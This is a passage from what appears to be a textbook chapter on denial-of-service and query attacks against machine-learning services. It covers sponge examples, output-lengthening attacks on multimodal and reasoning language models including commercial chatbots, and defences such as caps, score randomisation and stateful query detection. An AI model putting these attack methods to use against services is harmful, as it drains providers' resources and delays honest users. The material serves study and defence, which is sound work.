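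Object detectors, which locate every object in a scene, first produce many overlapping boxes for each object. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the best box and discards the ones that overlap it. Comparing every pair of n boxes takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 5,050 for 101 boxes and about 180 million for 19,000. An image that produces thousands of spurious boxes can therefore slow the detector down.

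The amount of computation an input can require varies most in language models. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Unfamiliar words in the input also add computation, because the model splits them into more tokens. In *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the word "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, a misspelling of it takes seven, and a string of 16 letters and slashes takes 16.

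### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues describe what they believe was the first denial-of-service attack on the learning component of a system. They consider three attackers:

- a white-box attacker;
- an interactive black-box attacker, who can make unlimited queries and measure the time or energy each one takes;
- a blind attacker, who can do neither and has to reuse sponge examples made on other models.

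The interactive attacker doesn't need labels or scores, and can still measure how long each answer takes when a service hides them. Defences that make evasion harder by withholding information therefore don't protect against slowdown attacks.

The attacker finds sponge examples with a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds new inputs from the best earlier ones:

1. Fill a pool with random inputs of the same size, for example 1,000 short texts.
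2. Submit each one and measure its time or energy.
3. Keep the costliest 10 percent as parents.
4. Join the left part of one parent to the right part of another, or mix the pixels of two parent images at random. Then change some of the words or pixels.
5. Return to step 2 with the new pool.

The white-box version replaces the measurement in step 2 with an estimate of the number of operations. The table gives its results on a graphics processor as multiples of the results for natural text of the same length.

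| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French translation | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German translation (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |

The effect varies greatly between tasks. The energy figures for random text also show that random characters alone can take a lot of energy to process, so an attacker can do some damage without any search.

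Black-box attackers who measured only time or only energy also found inputs that slowed an English-to-French translator or increased its energy use. Time was the noisier measurement because it depends on the state of the hardware. Blind attacks were much less effective. Sponge examples made for one translator took three others 1.6 to 3.3 times as long to process as natural text, compared with 43 times for a white-box attack on the original translator.

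Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's hosted Azure translator, using only its response times. They evolved a pool of 500 inputs of 50 characters each over 50 rounds, and repeated the attack four times. In all four runs they found inputs that took far longer than natural text, which averaged 1 ms. The slowest took about 6 seconds. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The whole study used about 200,000 queries. A customer sending 1,000 queries a day would need 25 days for one run of 25,000.

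The resulting factor of 6,000 needs some care. It divides the slowest sponge example by the average for natural text, and a very small denominator makes any ratio look large. Gu and colleagues recommend an amplification factor that compares like with like,

AF(x) = M(x) / median of M over matched ordinary inputs,

where M is the time, energy or other cost, and the ordinary inputs match the attack in the model, hardware and settings. The Azure baseline may also be too low if the service had stored some of the natural translations. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that Azure stored earlier answers, because inputs that had once been slow often became fast. Six seconds is still a long time to wait for a translation of 50 characters. But they submitted one input at a time, so the experiment doesn't tell us how long other customers waited.

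### Nearly uniform images

The same search had little effect on image classifiers. Even with white-box access, sponge images took only 1 to 3 percent more energy to process than natural photographs in a simulation of a chip that skips zeros. On graphics processors, the difference was too small to observe reliably.

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that the sponge images had large flat areas of a single colour. They explain the effect by following the numbers through three steps that many image networks repeat. A convolution scans the image for small patterns and produces numbers close to zero where there are none. Batch normalisation then rescales each number x using constants fixed during training:

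bn(x) = γ(x − μ) / √(v + ε) + β.

Here μ and v are the mean and variance recorded during training, γ and β are learnt, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. ReLU, the third step, keeps the result if it is positive. When γ is positive, this happens for every x above the threshold

θ = μ − β√(v + ε) / γ.

In common networks, the threshold θ is more often negative than positive. Suppose it is −0.1. If a flat image produces values between −0.05 and 0.05, they all exceed θ, and ReLU sets none of them to zero. If a busy photograph produces values spread evenly between −1 and 1, only 55 percent exceed θ, and ReLU sets the rest to zero. The same effect occurs in later layers, although the attacker has less control over them.

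The search is unnecessary, because Müller and Quiring got about as many non-zero activations as the earlier attacks by drawing pixel values at random from a very narrow range around a single shade. The table shows the share of activations that are non-zero after ReLU.

| Network | Natural photographs | Genetic search | Gradient attack | Nearly uniform images | Minutes per image, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
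| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.710 | 25 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 71 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 100 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.684 | 50 |

A nearly uniform image takes almost no time to make. A service could easily spot one image submitted over and over, so the attacker uses small random variations to produce many different ones. Attackers wanting less conspicuous images can pick the most uniform photographs from an existing collection, such as pictures of open sky. Both kinds of image increased the non-zero share on networks other than the one used to choose them, which makes the method suitable for blind attackers.

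However, Müller and Quiring measured activations, not time or energy. In the earlier experiments on ResNet-18, a 15 percent rise in non-zero activations increased the simulated energy by only 3 percent. The nearly uniform images raised activations by 20 percent, so they probably also add only a few percent to the energy. The attack is still weak, although these images take much less work to produce.

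Energy use can rise further on hardware whose workload depends closely on network activity. Spiking networks pass brief pulses between units and use little energy when there are none. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, increased the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times while keeping at least 98 percent of predictions unchanged. The attack could drain a sensor's battery with few changed predictions to alert its owner. But the attacker needs the model's weights and must run a separate optimisation for each input. A single perturbation for all inputs raised the number of operations by only 9 to 24 percent.

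### Flooding an object detector with boxes

Attacks on object detectors have produced larger delays. Gu and colleagues describe Groundswell, an attack that raised the number of candidate boxes on a small detector from 101 to about 19,000. The number of possible pairs of boxes rose by a factor of more than 35,000, but total running time rose only by a factor of 2.7, from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. Practical detectors filter boxes and make many comparisons in parallel, so the number of boxes is a poor guide to the delay.

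At the strongest setting, the detector also missed 82 percent of the objects it had found before. At a gentler setting, it still found 64 percent of them and took 24.0 ms. Only the strongest setting would have pushed the detector past the experiment's 30 ms deadline, and a company that monitors accuracy would probably notice that attack.

Black-box attackers also face the problem that an attack built on one detector may fail on another. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on non-maximum suppression across 15 YOLO detectors. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the detector, and each of three defences removed their effect on the number of detections. DetStorm, a physical attack not among the four, reportedly caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 112 metres.

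Most research on attacks that increase a model's computation still assumes white-box access. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 works on attacks at prediction time. Only three include a black-box attack, among them the works on sponge examples and nearly uniform images. For six of the others, inputs made with white-box access can transfer to other models.

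### From slow requests to a growing queue

Whether slow inputs deny service to anyone depends on how much spare capacity the system has. Suppose one server handles 80 requests a second, one at a time, and each takes 10 ms. It is then busy for 800 ms of every second, a load of 80 percent. If an attacker sends 5 percent of the requests and each of these takes 100 ms, the mean service time is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5 ms.

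The load is 80 × 14.5 = 1,160 ms of work per second, or 116 percent of the server's capacity. The server falls behind by 0.16 seconds every second, so after a minute a new request waits about 9.6 seconds, and the queue keeps growing until the attack ends. Honest customers' requests still take 10 ms once the server reaches them.

Delays become serious well before the load reaches 100 percent. If requests arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of

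W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

where λ is the arrival rate, S is the service time and ρ is the load. The square means that a few very slow requests matter more than the average suggests.

| Share of requests that take 100 ms | Mean service time | Load | Average wait before service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 ms | 80% | 20 ms |
| 1% | 10.9 ms | 87% | 62 ms |
| 2% | 11.8 ms | 94% | 213 ms |
| 5% | 14.5 ms | 116% | grows without limit |

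Five percent of the traffic is four requests a second, or 345,600 a day. A customer allowed 1,000 queries a day, with no limit on how fast they are sent, could sustain that rate for just over four minutes. By then a new request would wait 40 seconds, and the server would take nearly three more minutes to clear the backlog. The customer could therefore disrupt the service for about seven minutes a day.

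This assumes inputs that take ten times as long as usual, which nobody has shown for an ordinary image classifier. If sponge images added 3 percent to the processing time, as they did to the simulated energy use, the load would reach only 82 percent even if every request were a sponge. In a language service with the same traffic, if sponge texts took 26 times as long as normal, as in the German translation test, they would push the load to 100 percent by making up just 1 percent of requests.

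A company with many servers can add more when the queue grows. The attack then raises the company's bill instead of its customers' waiting time. Gu and colleagues therefore argue that a model's slowdown alone is a poor measure of harm to a system. They recommend measuring honest users' delays during an attack, including those for the slowest 5 percent and 1 percent of their requests, and the number of useful requests completed per second. Few reports of the attacks described here include these measurements.

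### Longer outputs from multimodal and reasoning models

The most direct way to slow a language model is to make its answer longer. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does this to models that answer questions about images. The attacker may alter up to 5 percent of the image's area, leaves the written question unchanged, and sees only the finished response.

The attack first uses a genetic algorithm to search for small patches that make the response as long as possible. It then reduces the change to the image while keeping the response above a chosen length. This second stage works like HopSkipJump, except that the boundary lies between long and short responses instead of between two labels. The random probes must also be larger because the attacker can edit only part of the image. When the editable area is 5 percent, they must be larger by a factor of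 √20 ≈ 4.5.

Xing and colleagues tested four open models on photographs from the MSCOCO collection, with a limit of 512 tokens for BLIP-Large and 1,024 for the other three.

| Model | Increase in response time | Increase in energy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 48% | 41% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 142% | 130% |
| InternVL3-8B | 293% | 250% |

InternVL3's responses to altered images averaged 1,022 tokens, almost the limit, compared with about 244 for unaltered images. Much of the extra text was repetition, and the share of four-token sequences that were repeats rose from 8 percent to about 66 percent. The models always output the most likely next token and had no controls on repetition, which may have made such loops more common than in a deployed product.

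The attack also worked on three commercial services with at most 500 queries each. The times are as seen by the customer.

| Service | Increase in response length | Response time compared with unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 81.5% | 2.25× |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 42.4% | 1.82× |
| Claude-Sonnet-4-6 | 37.6% | 2.29× |

Response time rose by more than response length in all three cases, most of all for Claude, so something besides the number of tokens may have contributed. Varying load on the provider's servers is one possibility, although Xing and colleagues sent altered and unaltered images in random order to reduce this problem. A doubling is also far smaller than the increases reported for translation. It would matter to a service running close to capacity, but an attacker would need to send a large share of the traffic to overload a service with spare capacity.

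Larger models took more queries. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 2-billion-parameter model reached the output limit within 500 queries on 92 percent of images, while the 32-billion-parameter model did so on only 36 percent.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can be much longer than the answer. In *Inducing Overthink* (2026), the attacker uses a genetic search to introduce logical faults into problems, so that the model repeatedly fails and corrects itself. This lengthened responses from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, GPT-o3 and Gemini-2.5. Inputs evolved on a small open model kept much of their effect on large commercial ones. This transfer helps the attacker because the search takes many queries, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

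The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other black-box attacks that use the target's responses to guide their search. Crabs expands a request into a tree of related ones, and ThinkTrap searches a simplified numerical space and converts the results back into text.

*ReasoningBomb* (2026) argues that an effective attack should use a short prompt, as in classic denial-of-service attacks on networks, where a small request triggers a large reply. If a 50-token prompt produces 10,000 tokens, the output is 200 times as long as the prompt. For a 5,000-token prompt, the same output is only twice as long. Pricing also matters, because a provider that charges for every output token passes most of the cost back to the attacker, while one that charges a flat price per request does not.

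### Outages caused by errors

An attacker can also overload the people who act on a system's answers. In the earlier example of an intrusion detector, staff received about 110 alarms a day, ten of them real. If three analysts work eight hours each and spend five minutes on every alarm, they can check 288 a day. An attacker can fill the rest of their time by sending 178 harmless connections a day that the detector labels "intrusion". If the attacker sends more, a backlog grows and real alarms are delayed.

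The queue arithmetic is the same for analysts as for the server, but an analyst takes 300 seconds where the server takes 10 ms. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries a day could disrupt the sign service for minutes, but could keep these analysts overloaded every day. The inputs are adversarial examples with the target label "intrusion", so the attacker can search for them with ordinary evasion methods. The attack also affects other users without changing the detector's weights, because false and real alarms go to the same analysts.

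In traffic, errors do harm when they trigger a safety response. Papernot and colleagues described an attacker stopping a car by making its vision system misread a scene. Under draft safety standards described by Shumailov and colleagues, a self-driving car that becomes confused should slow to a stop in its lane and alert the driver. This is safer than driving on, but it makes the attacker's job easier, because the attacker doesn't need to make the car detect a stop sign if any contradictory or late answer will stop it. In a lane with one car every two seconds, a car that stops for a minute holds up 30 others.

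Gu and colleagues call this attack denial of action and treat it separately from latency attacks because it adds no computation. A limit on computing time would not prevent it. Neither Papernot and colleagues nor Shumailov and colleagues tested such an attack on a vehicle, so they argue for how a car should respond but did not measure how often an attacker could stop one.

### What caps cost legitimate users

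Shumailov and colleagues propose a simple cap to defend against inputs that take excessive time or energy to process. Before deployment, the company measures the time or energy that natural inputs take and sets a cut-off. The system then stops any request that exceeds the cut-off and returns an error.

In the queue example, a cut-off of 30 ms would reduce the mean service time during the attack to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11 ms, and the load to 88 percent. A cut-off of 60 ms would leave the load at 100 percent. The safe value depends on the attacker's share of the traffic, which the company can't know in advance. If the attacker sent 20 percent of the requests, the cut-off would have to be below 22.5 ms to keep the load under 100 percent.

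A low cut-off also rejects legitimate requests. Suppose 1 percent of them need 40 ms, perhaps because the photograph shows a junction full of signs. At 76 legitimate requests a second, a 30 ms cut-off would reject about 66,000 a day, after the server had spent 30 ms on each. If the cut-off also includes time spent in the queue, it will reject even requests that need little computation when the service is busy.

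Another problem with capping time is that a limit that suits one machine might cut off normal requests on another. Shumailov and colleagues found that energy and latency sometimes differed by up to a factor of ten between two servers with similar configurations. A cap on the number of tokens or operations gives the same result on every machine, though it doesn't guarantee a particular response time.

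Capping a language model's output limits the damage but may cut off useful answers. Qwen3-VL's responses to unaltered photographs averaged about 403 tokens, so a limit of 512 would hold the average increase from an attack to at most 27 percent, compared with 133 percent under the actual limit of 1,024. It would also truncate any response to an unaltered photograph that ran longer than 512 tokens.

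Xing and colleagues tested two more selective controls on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, using 100 pairs of altered and unaltered images for each model. A repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, shortened responses to altered images by 45 and 66 percent, respectively. It also changed 94 and 51 of the 100 responses to unaltered images. The average length of those responses hardly changed, and some may have been just as good, but the penalty affected far more than the attack. The other control stopped generation when recent text became too repetitive. It shortened responses to altered images by 27 and 36 percent, and cut off only 29 and 26 of the 100.

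The position of a cap matters as much as its size. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work that enters a computationally heavy step, from emission caps, which limit only the results that leave it. If a detector returns at most 300 objects but first compares 19,000 boxes with one another, the limit of 300 avoids almost none of the comparisons. If it keeps only the 1,000 highest-scoring boxes before comparing them, it needs at most 499,500 comparisons instead of about 180 million. But an attacker who creates more than 1,000 spurious boxes with high scores can push out the box for a real pedestrian. The detector answers on time but misses the pedestrian, so the cap has turned an availability violation into an integrity violation.

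## How a service can limit and detect attack queries

A query attacker learns only what the service answers, so a company can resist the attack without changing its network. The simplest measure is to answer fewer queries. If the sign service cut its daily limit from 1,000 queries to 100, the CIFAR-10 results suggest that a typical attacker who sees scores and accepts any wrong label would still finish within a day, but a label-only attacker who wants a chosen label would need about 50 days instead of five. The lower limit would also stop an honest customer from sorting 300 photographs in a day, and an attacker could send more queries by using several accounts. A rate limit therefore works best when the company also makes attacks require more queries.

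### Coarser and noisier answers

A company can withhold scores entirely, but its customers then can't tell a confident answer from a doubtful one. Rounding the scores is a milder restriction. If the service rounds to two decimal places, an attacker who has raised the score for "speed limit" from 0.020 to 0.023 sees 0.02 both times. The attacker can still see the effect of a larger change to the image that raises the score to 0.05, so rounding mainly hinders attackers who measure very small effects.

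Random noise makes all comparisons between answers less reliable, but it can also change the label. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that adding noise to the inputs of a CIFAR-10 network lowered its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and that the Square Attack still succeeded on 79 percent of images. An attacker can also repeat a query and average the answers. Averaging k answers divides the typical error by √k, so averaging 25 answers reduces it to a fifth.

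### Random logit scaling

The defence that gives *Random Logit Scaling* its name changes the scores without ever changing the label. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class and then converts the logits to probabilities, pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σ e^zⱼ. Before this conversion, the service multiplies all the logits by a positive number m, which it draws afresh for each query. The ratio between any two probabilities becomes

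p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m.

A ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the classes keep their order, but the gaps between them vary from query to query. Suppose an attacker has altered a stop sign and made real progress. Ignoring all classes except "stop" and "give way", the answers might be:

| Image | True ratio | True margin | m | Reported ratio | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.59 |
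| Altered | 2 | 0.33 | 3 | 8 | 0.78 |

The altered image is much closer to a wrong label but seems further away, so the attacker discards it.

In the tests, the attacker knows the defence and its code but not the value of m, and can make 10,000 queries per image. The table shows success rates when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.05 and the service draws m evenly from 0.5 to 10 or from 0.5 to 1,000.

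| Target | Attack | No defence | m up to 10 | m up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% |
| | NES | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| | NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |

With the wider range, 99 percent of the values of m are above 10. At m = 10, a ratio of 15 becomes about 577 billion, so the customer sees a score of practically 1 for "stop", which reveals little more than the label. The Square Attack's remaining successes on ImageNet took only 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence. They probably came from large early changes that happened to flip the label, with little guidance from the scores.

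The protection weakens if the attacker can alter each image more or send more queries. On ResNet-18 with the wider range, doubling the perturbation budget raised the Square Attack's success rate to 85 percent. At the original budget, averaging 100 answers for each altered image raised it to about 73 percent.

Accuracy does not fall, but the scores become less trustworthy. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.7 percent to 4.0 percent with the narrower range and 4.5 percent with the wider one. This would affect the app that shows drivers a sign only when its score exceeds 0.90. With two classes and m between 0.5 and 10, a sign with a true score of 0.95 would disappear on about one request in 39, and a sign with a true score of 0.60 would appear on nearly half of requests.

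### Dashed Line Defense

*Dashed Line Defense* reshapes the margin by a fixed rule, so the same image always gets the same answer and averaging repeated queries gains the attacker nothing. The rule divides the possible margins, measured in logits, into bands of width τ. Let t be the distance of the true margin from the bottom of its band, b. The service reports one of two values:

- upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)t, which falls as the true margin falls;
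- lower branch: b + hτ − ht, which rises as the true margin falls.

The branch alternates between narrow strips of the band. With the settings from the main tests, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, each band has 50 strips. An attacker who gradually improves an image might see these values:

| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.20 | upper | 4.04 |
| 3.10 | lower | 0.87 |
| 2.90 | upper | 3.83 |
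| 2.80 | lower | 0.96 |

The attacker accepts the second image because the reported margin has dropped to 0.87. Every better image in the same band has a higher reported margin, so an attacker who accepts only lower values is stuck. Searching for higher values instead doesn't solve the problem, because the upper branch is misleading in that direction.

The tests used the Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image, a perturbation budget of 0.05, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly. The researchers also tried three modified tactics, with settings chosen to favour the attacker. The most effective tactic against this defence sometimes accepts an image that looks worse. The table gives the share of photographs that each network still classified correctly after the attack.

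| Network | Ordinary attack, no defence | Ordinary attack, defended | Modified tactic, defended | Modified tactic, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 72.3% | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The fourth column may not show the worst case, although *Dashed Line Defense* treats it as such. The last column shows that the modified tactic was a poor attack even on undefended networks, so a better one might lower accuracy much further. None of the tactics used the defence's formula, which always turns different true margins into different reported ones. Someone who knew τ and h could therefore in principle recover the true margins, so the result depends on keeping these settings secret. In the tests of random scaling, by contrast, the attacker lacked only a number that changes with every query.

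Customers still get the same labels, with almost no extra computation, but the scores can mislead them. A true margin of 3.10 means that the top class is 22 times as probable as the runner-up. The reported margin of 0.87 makes it look only 2.4 times as probable, while a nearly identical photograph may get a reported margin of 3.83, which makes the top class look 46 times as probable.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* compares its defence with random scaling, and shares an author with the scaling paper. With 1,000 queries per image, the Square Attack succeeded on 31 percent of CIFAR-10 images against gradient confusion and on 47 percent against random scaling. Gradient confusion added about 15 percent to the time per answer and changed the scores more on average. On a vision transformer, the paper's two adaptive attacks succeeded 24 and 30 percent of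 the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary Square Attack. The adaptive attacks were evidently not well suited to this defence, and a more suitable attack might do better.

### Attacks that ignore the scores

All three defences keep the network's top label, so the decision boundary is unchanged. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, which use only labels, therefore work as well as before. Both *Random Logit Scaling* and *Dashed Line Defense* acknowledge this limitation.

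Transfer attacks also avoid the defences, because the attacker can make the altered image on a surrogate without using the service's scores. An image that would have fooled the network before the company changed the scores will still fool it. To resist such images, the company has to change the network itself, for example through ensemble adversarial training.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

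Label-only attackers need thousands of queries, most of them slight variations on one image. Stateful detection looks for this pattern. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the service stores a compact description of each query and compares new queries with the stored ones. If the similarity passes a threshold, the service rejects the query or bans the account.

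Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, keep a separate history for each user. A neural network e converts each image to a short list of numbers, placing images that look alike close together. For a new query x, the detector finds the k nearest earlier queries and computes their mean distance:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖e(x) − e(xᵢ)‖₂.

The detector flags a query x if d(x), which measures its distance from the account's earlier queries, is below a threshold. d(x) is large for a customer who uploads 51 different signs and small for one who uploads 51 versions of the same stop sign. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), the detector empties its history after each alarm and needs k more queries before it can raise another. With k = 50, an attack of 5,000 queries can cause at most 98 alarms. One alarm may be enough for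 the service to ban an account, but the attacker can continue from another account, whose history is empty.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares queries from all accounts. It rounds pixel values coarsely, then computes a hash of each of many short stretches of the image. A hash is a short code that almost always differs if the data differ at all, but after rounding, small changes to the image usually leave it the same. For example, if values from 100 to 149 all count as one level, changing a pixel from 120 to 124 does not affect the hash. The detector flags an image that shares many hashes with an earlier one. Looking up hashes is fast enough for a large shared database, but using one means that honest customers' images are also compared with one another.

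### Adding the order of the scores

Similarity alone can't distinguish an attack from a surveillance camera that uploads a nearly identical picture every second. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test based on how the scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of ordinary camera frames to vary without a trend.

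Their detector works in two phases:

1. Group similar queries using hashes, with secret random numbers in the rounding step. Pass a group to the second phase once it has at least 15 queries.
2. Note the label that the network gave the first image in the group, and list that label's score for every image in order. Flag the group if the scores are correlated over time.

The second phase uses the Ljung–Box test. For n scores, let rⱼ be the correlation between scores that are j queries apart. The test statistic is

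Q = n(n + 2) Σ rⱼ² / (n − j).

Suppose the test considers only neighbouring scores in a group of 15. If their correlation is 0.7, Q is 8.9, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about 0.3 percent of the time. If the correlation is 0.2, Q is 0.7, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about 39 percent of the time. The detector flags a group when this probability is below 2.5 percent, so it would flag the group in the first case but not in the second.

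Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with ordinary photographs and camera stills. The table gives averages over five attacks. The true positive rate is the share of attack queries that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign queries it flags.

| Detector | True positives, CIFAR-10 | False positives, CIFAR-10 | True positives, ImageNet | False positives, ImageNet |
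|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |

The paper's summary compares its results with a baseline true positive rate of 97 percent and false positive rate of 42 percent, but these figures come from different datasets. The summary also calls 6 percent a maximum, but it is an average, and the rate for the Boundary Attack was 9 percent.

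Blacklight's false positive rate depends heavily on the test data. Camera stills made up 2,000 of the 7,000 benign images, so a detector that flagged every still and nothing else would have a rate of 29 percent. A service whose customers rarely upload similar pictures should have far fewer false alarms.

The second phase needs little computation or memory. On an ordinary processor, the detector took about 5 ms per ImageNet query and used around 25 megabytes.

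### What a 6 percent false positive rate means

Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, of which 1,000 come from attackers. At the ImageNet rates, the two-phase detector flags all 1,000 attack queries. It also flags 6 percent of the 999,000 honest ones, which is 59,940. Only 1.6 percent of the flagged queries belong to an attack. By Bayes' rule, if π is the share of queries that come from attackers, the share of flags that are correct is

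π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The result depends strongly on π:

| Share of queries from attackers | Correct flags, two-phase detector | Correct flags, default Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 14% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 19% |

If 0.1 percent of queries are attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half the flags to be correct. At the current rate, if the service banned accounts at their first flag and false flags were random, 71 percent of honest customers who sent 20 images would lose their accounts. False flags would probably be concentrated among customers with similar pictures, who would trigger them repeatedly.

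Lee and colleagues' general definition of the false positive rate matches the one used here, but their section on these results defines the rate as the share of flagged queries that are honest. Blacklight's 31 percent on CIFAR-10 is close to the 29 percent expected from flagging every still, which suggests that the general definition is the right one.

In tests on whole sequences of 50 queries, the two-phase detector flagged none of the 300 honest sequences for either dataset, while default Blacklight flagged at least 96 of every 100 camera sequences. Zero flags in 300 sequences is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1 percent. At a 1 percent rate, if one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, only about 9 percent of flags would be correct. A company could reasonably use such flags to slow an account down or ask for a human review, but they would be weak grounds for a ban.

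### What detectors miss

On average, the two-phase detector needed 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The Square Attack needed a median of only 31 queries against the ImageNet network Inception-v3, so many such attacks could finish before the detector identified them. Detection works better against longer attacks, and withholding scores makes attacks longer, so the two defences work well together.

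Some sequences from honest customers may also have a trend. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign fills more of each frame and its score may rise steadily. This pattern would be common among customers of a sign recogniser, but the surveillance footage in the tests may not contain it.

A detector that compares queries has nothing to compare if the attacker sends only one. This happens when an adversarial example transfers at the first attempt, or when a blind attacker trains a surrogate without contacting the service. Someone who uploads 800 different photographs to collect labels for a surrogate may also look like an ordinary customer, because the photographs aren't variations on one image.

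Attackers have defeated several published detectors by adapting to them, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes part of this weakness to comparing queries only one pair at a time. Lee and colleagues tested the first phase of their detector against one established adaptive method, which failed on all 20 images from each dataset within 50,000 queries. But that method is older than the detector, and an attack designed to evade both phases would be a harder test.

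### Queries that cost more than others

The query counts so far weight all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that this is wrong for systems meant to catch malware or harmful content, because the service may slow down or suspend an account when the classifier labels an upload "bad". The classifier's ordinary answer triggers this response, so the service doesn't need a stateful detector for it.

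If an ordinary query costs 1 and a flagged one costs c, an attack with N queries, F of them flagged, costs (N − F) + cF. Compare two attacks:

| Attack | Queries | Flagged | Cost if c = 1 | Cost if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| B | 3,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,900 |

Attack A is cheaper when c is below 6 and attack B is cheaper when c is above 6, but a ranking by total queries would always put A first.

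Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing label-only attacks send many flagged queries. Their versions send 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but increase total queries, moderately in some cases and greatly in others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) generalises the idea with attacks that minimise the total cost for any value of c.

Even the reduced number of flagged queries may be too high for an attacker. Near the decision boundary, about half of HopSkipJump's probes fall on each side, so 5,000 queries might include 2,500 flagged ones. Reducing that by a factor of 7.3 would leave about 340. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred are plenty to alert defenders, who may respond with block lists or human intervention. If a service suspended accounts after ten flags, the attacker would lose 34 accounts.

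The comparison between score-based and label-only attacks can also change when flagged queries harm the attacker more than unflagged ones. A score-based attacker who starts from a malicious file is flagged on every query until the attack succeeds, so an attack that takes 50 queries produces 49 flags. A label-only attacker starts from a file that the classifier accepts and can try to keep later queries accepted too. For the sign recogniser, the total number of queries remains a fair measure, because neither "stop" nor "speed limit" triggers any action against the customer.

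## How the assumed attacker compares with deployed systems

The traffic-sign service answers up to 1,000 queries a day from any customer, but many companies never let outsiders query their models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the access that attack papers assume with the access that 271 people who work with AI in industry said their systems give.

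### What 271 practitioners reported

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media, Slack communities and LinkedIn. Their anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions about each participant's background, their views on security, and one AI project. The project questions included who could see the training data, weights and outputs, and how many inputs an outsider could submit. Just over half of the participants had models in production.

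The table shows what the systems make available to third parties, meaning anyone outside the company. It leaves out a few rare combinations.

| Access for third parties | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Submit inputs only | 7.4% |
| Inputs, outputs and training data, but not weights | 2.6% |
| Inputs, outputs and weights, but not training data | 1.8% |
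| Everything | 1.8% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

Among participants who answered all the relevant questions, about 44 percent allow queries and return outputs, and about 34 percent give no access.

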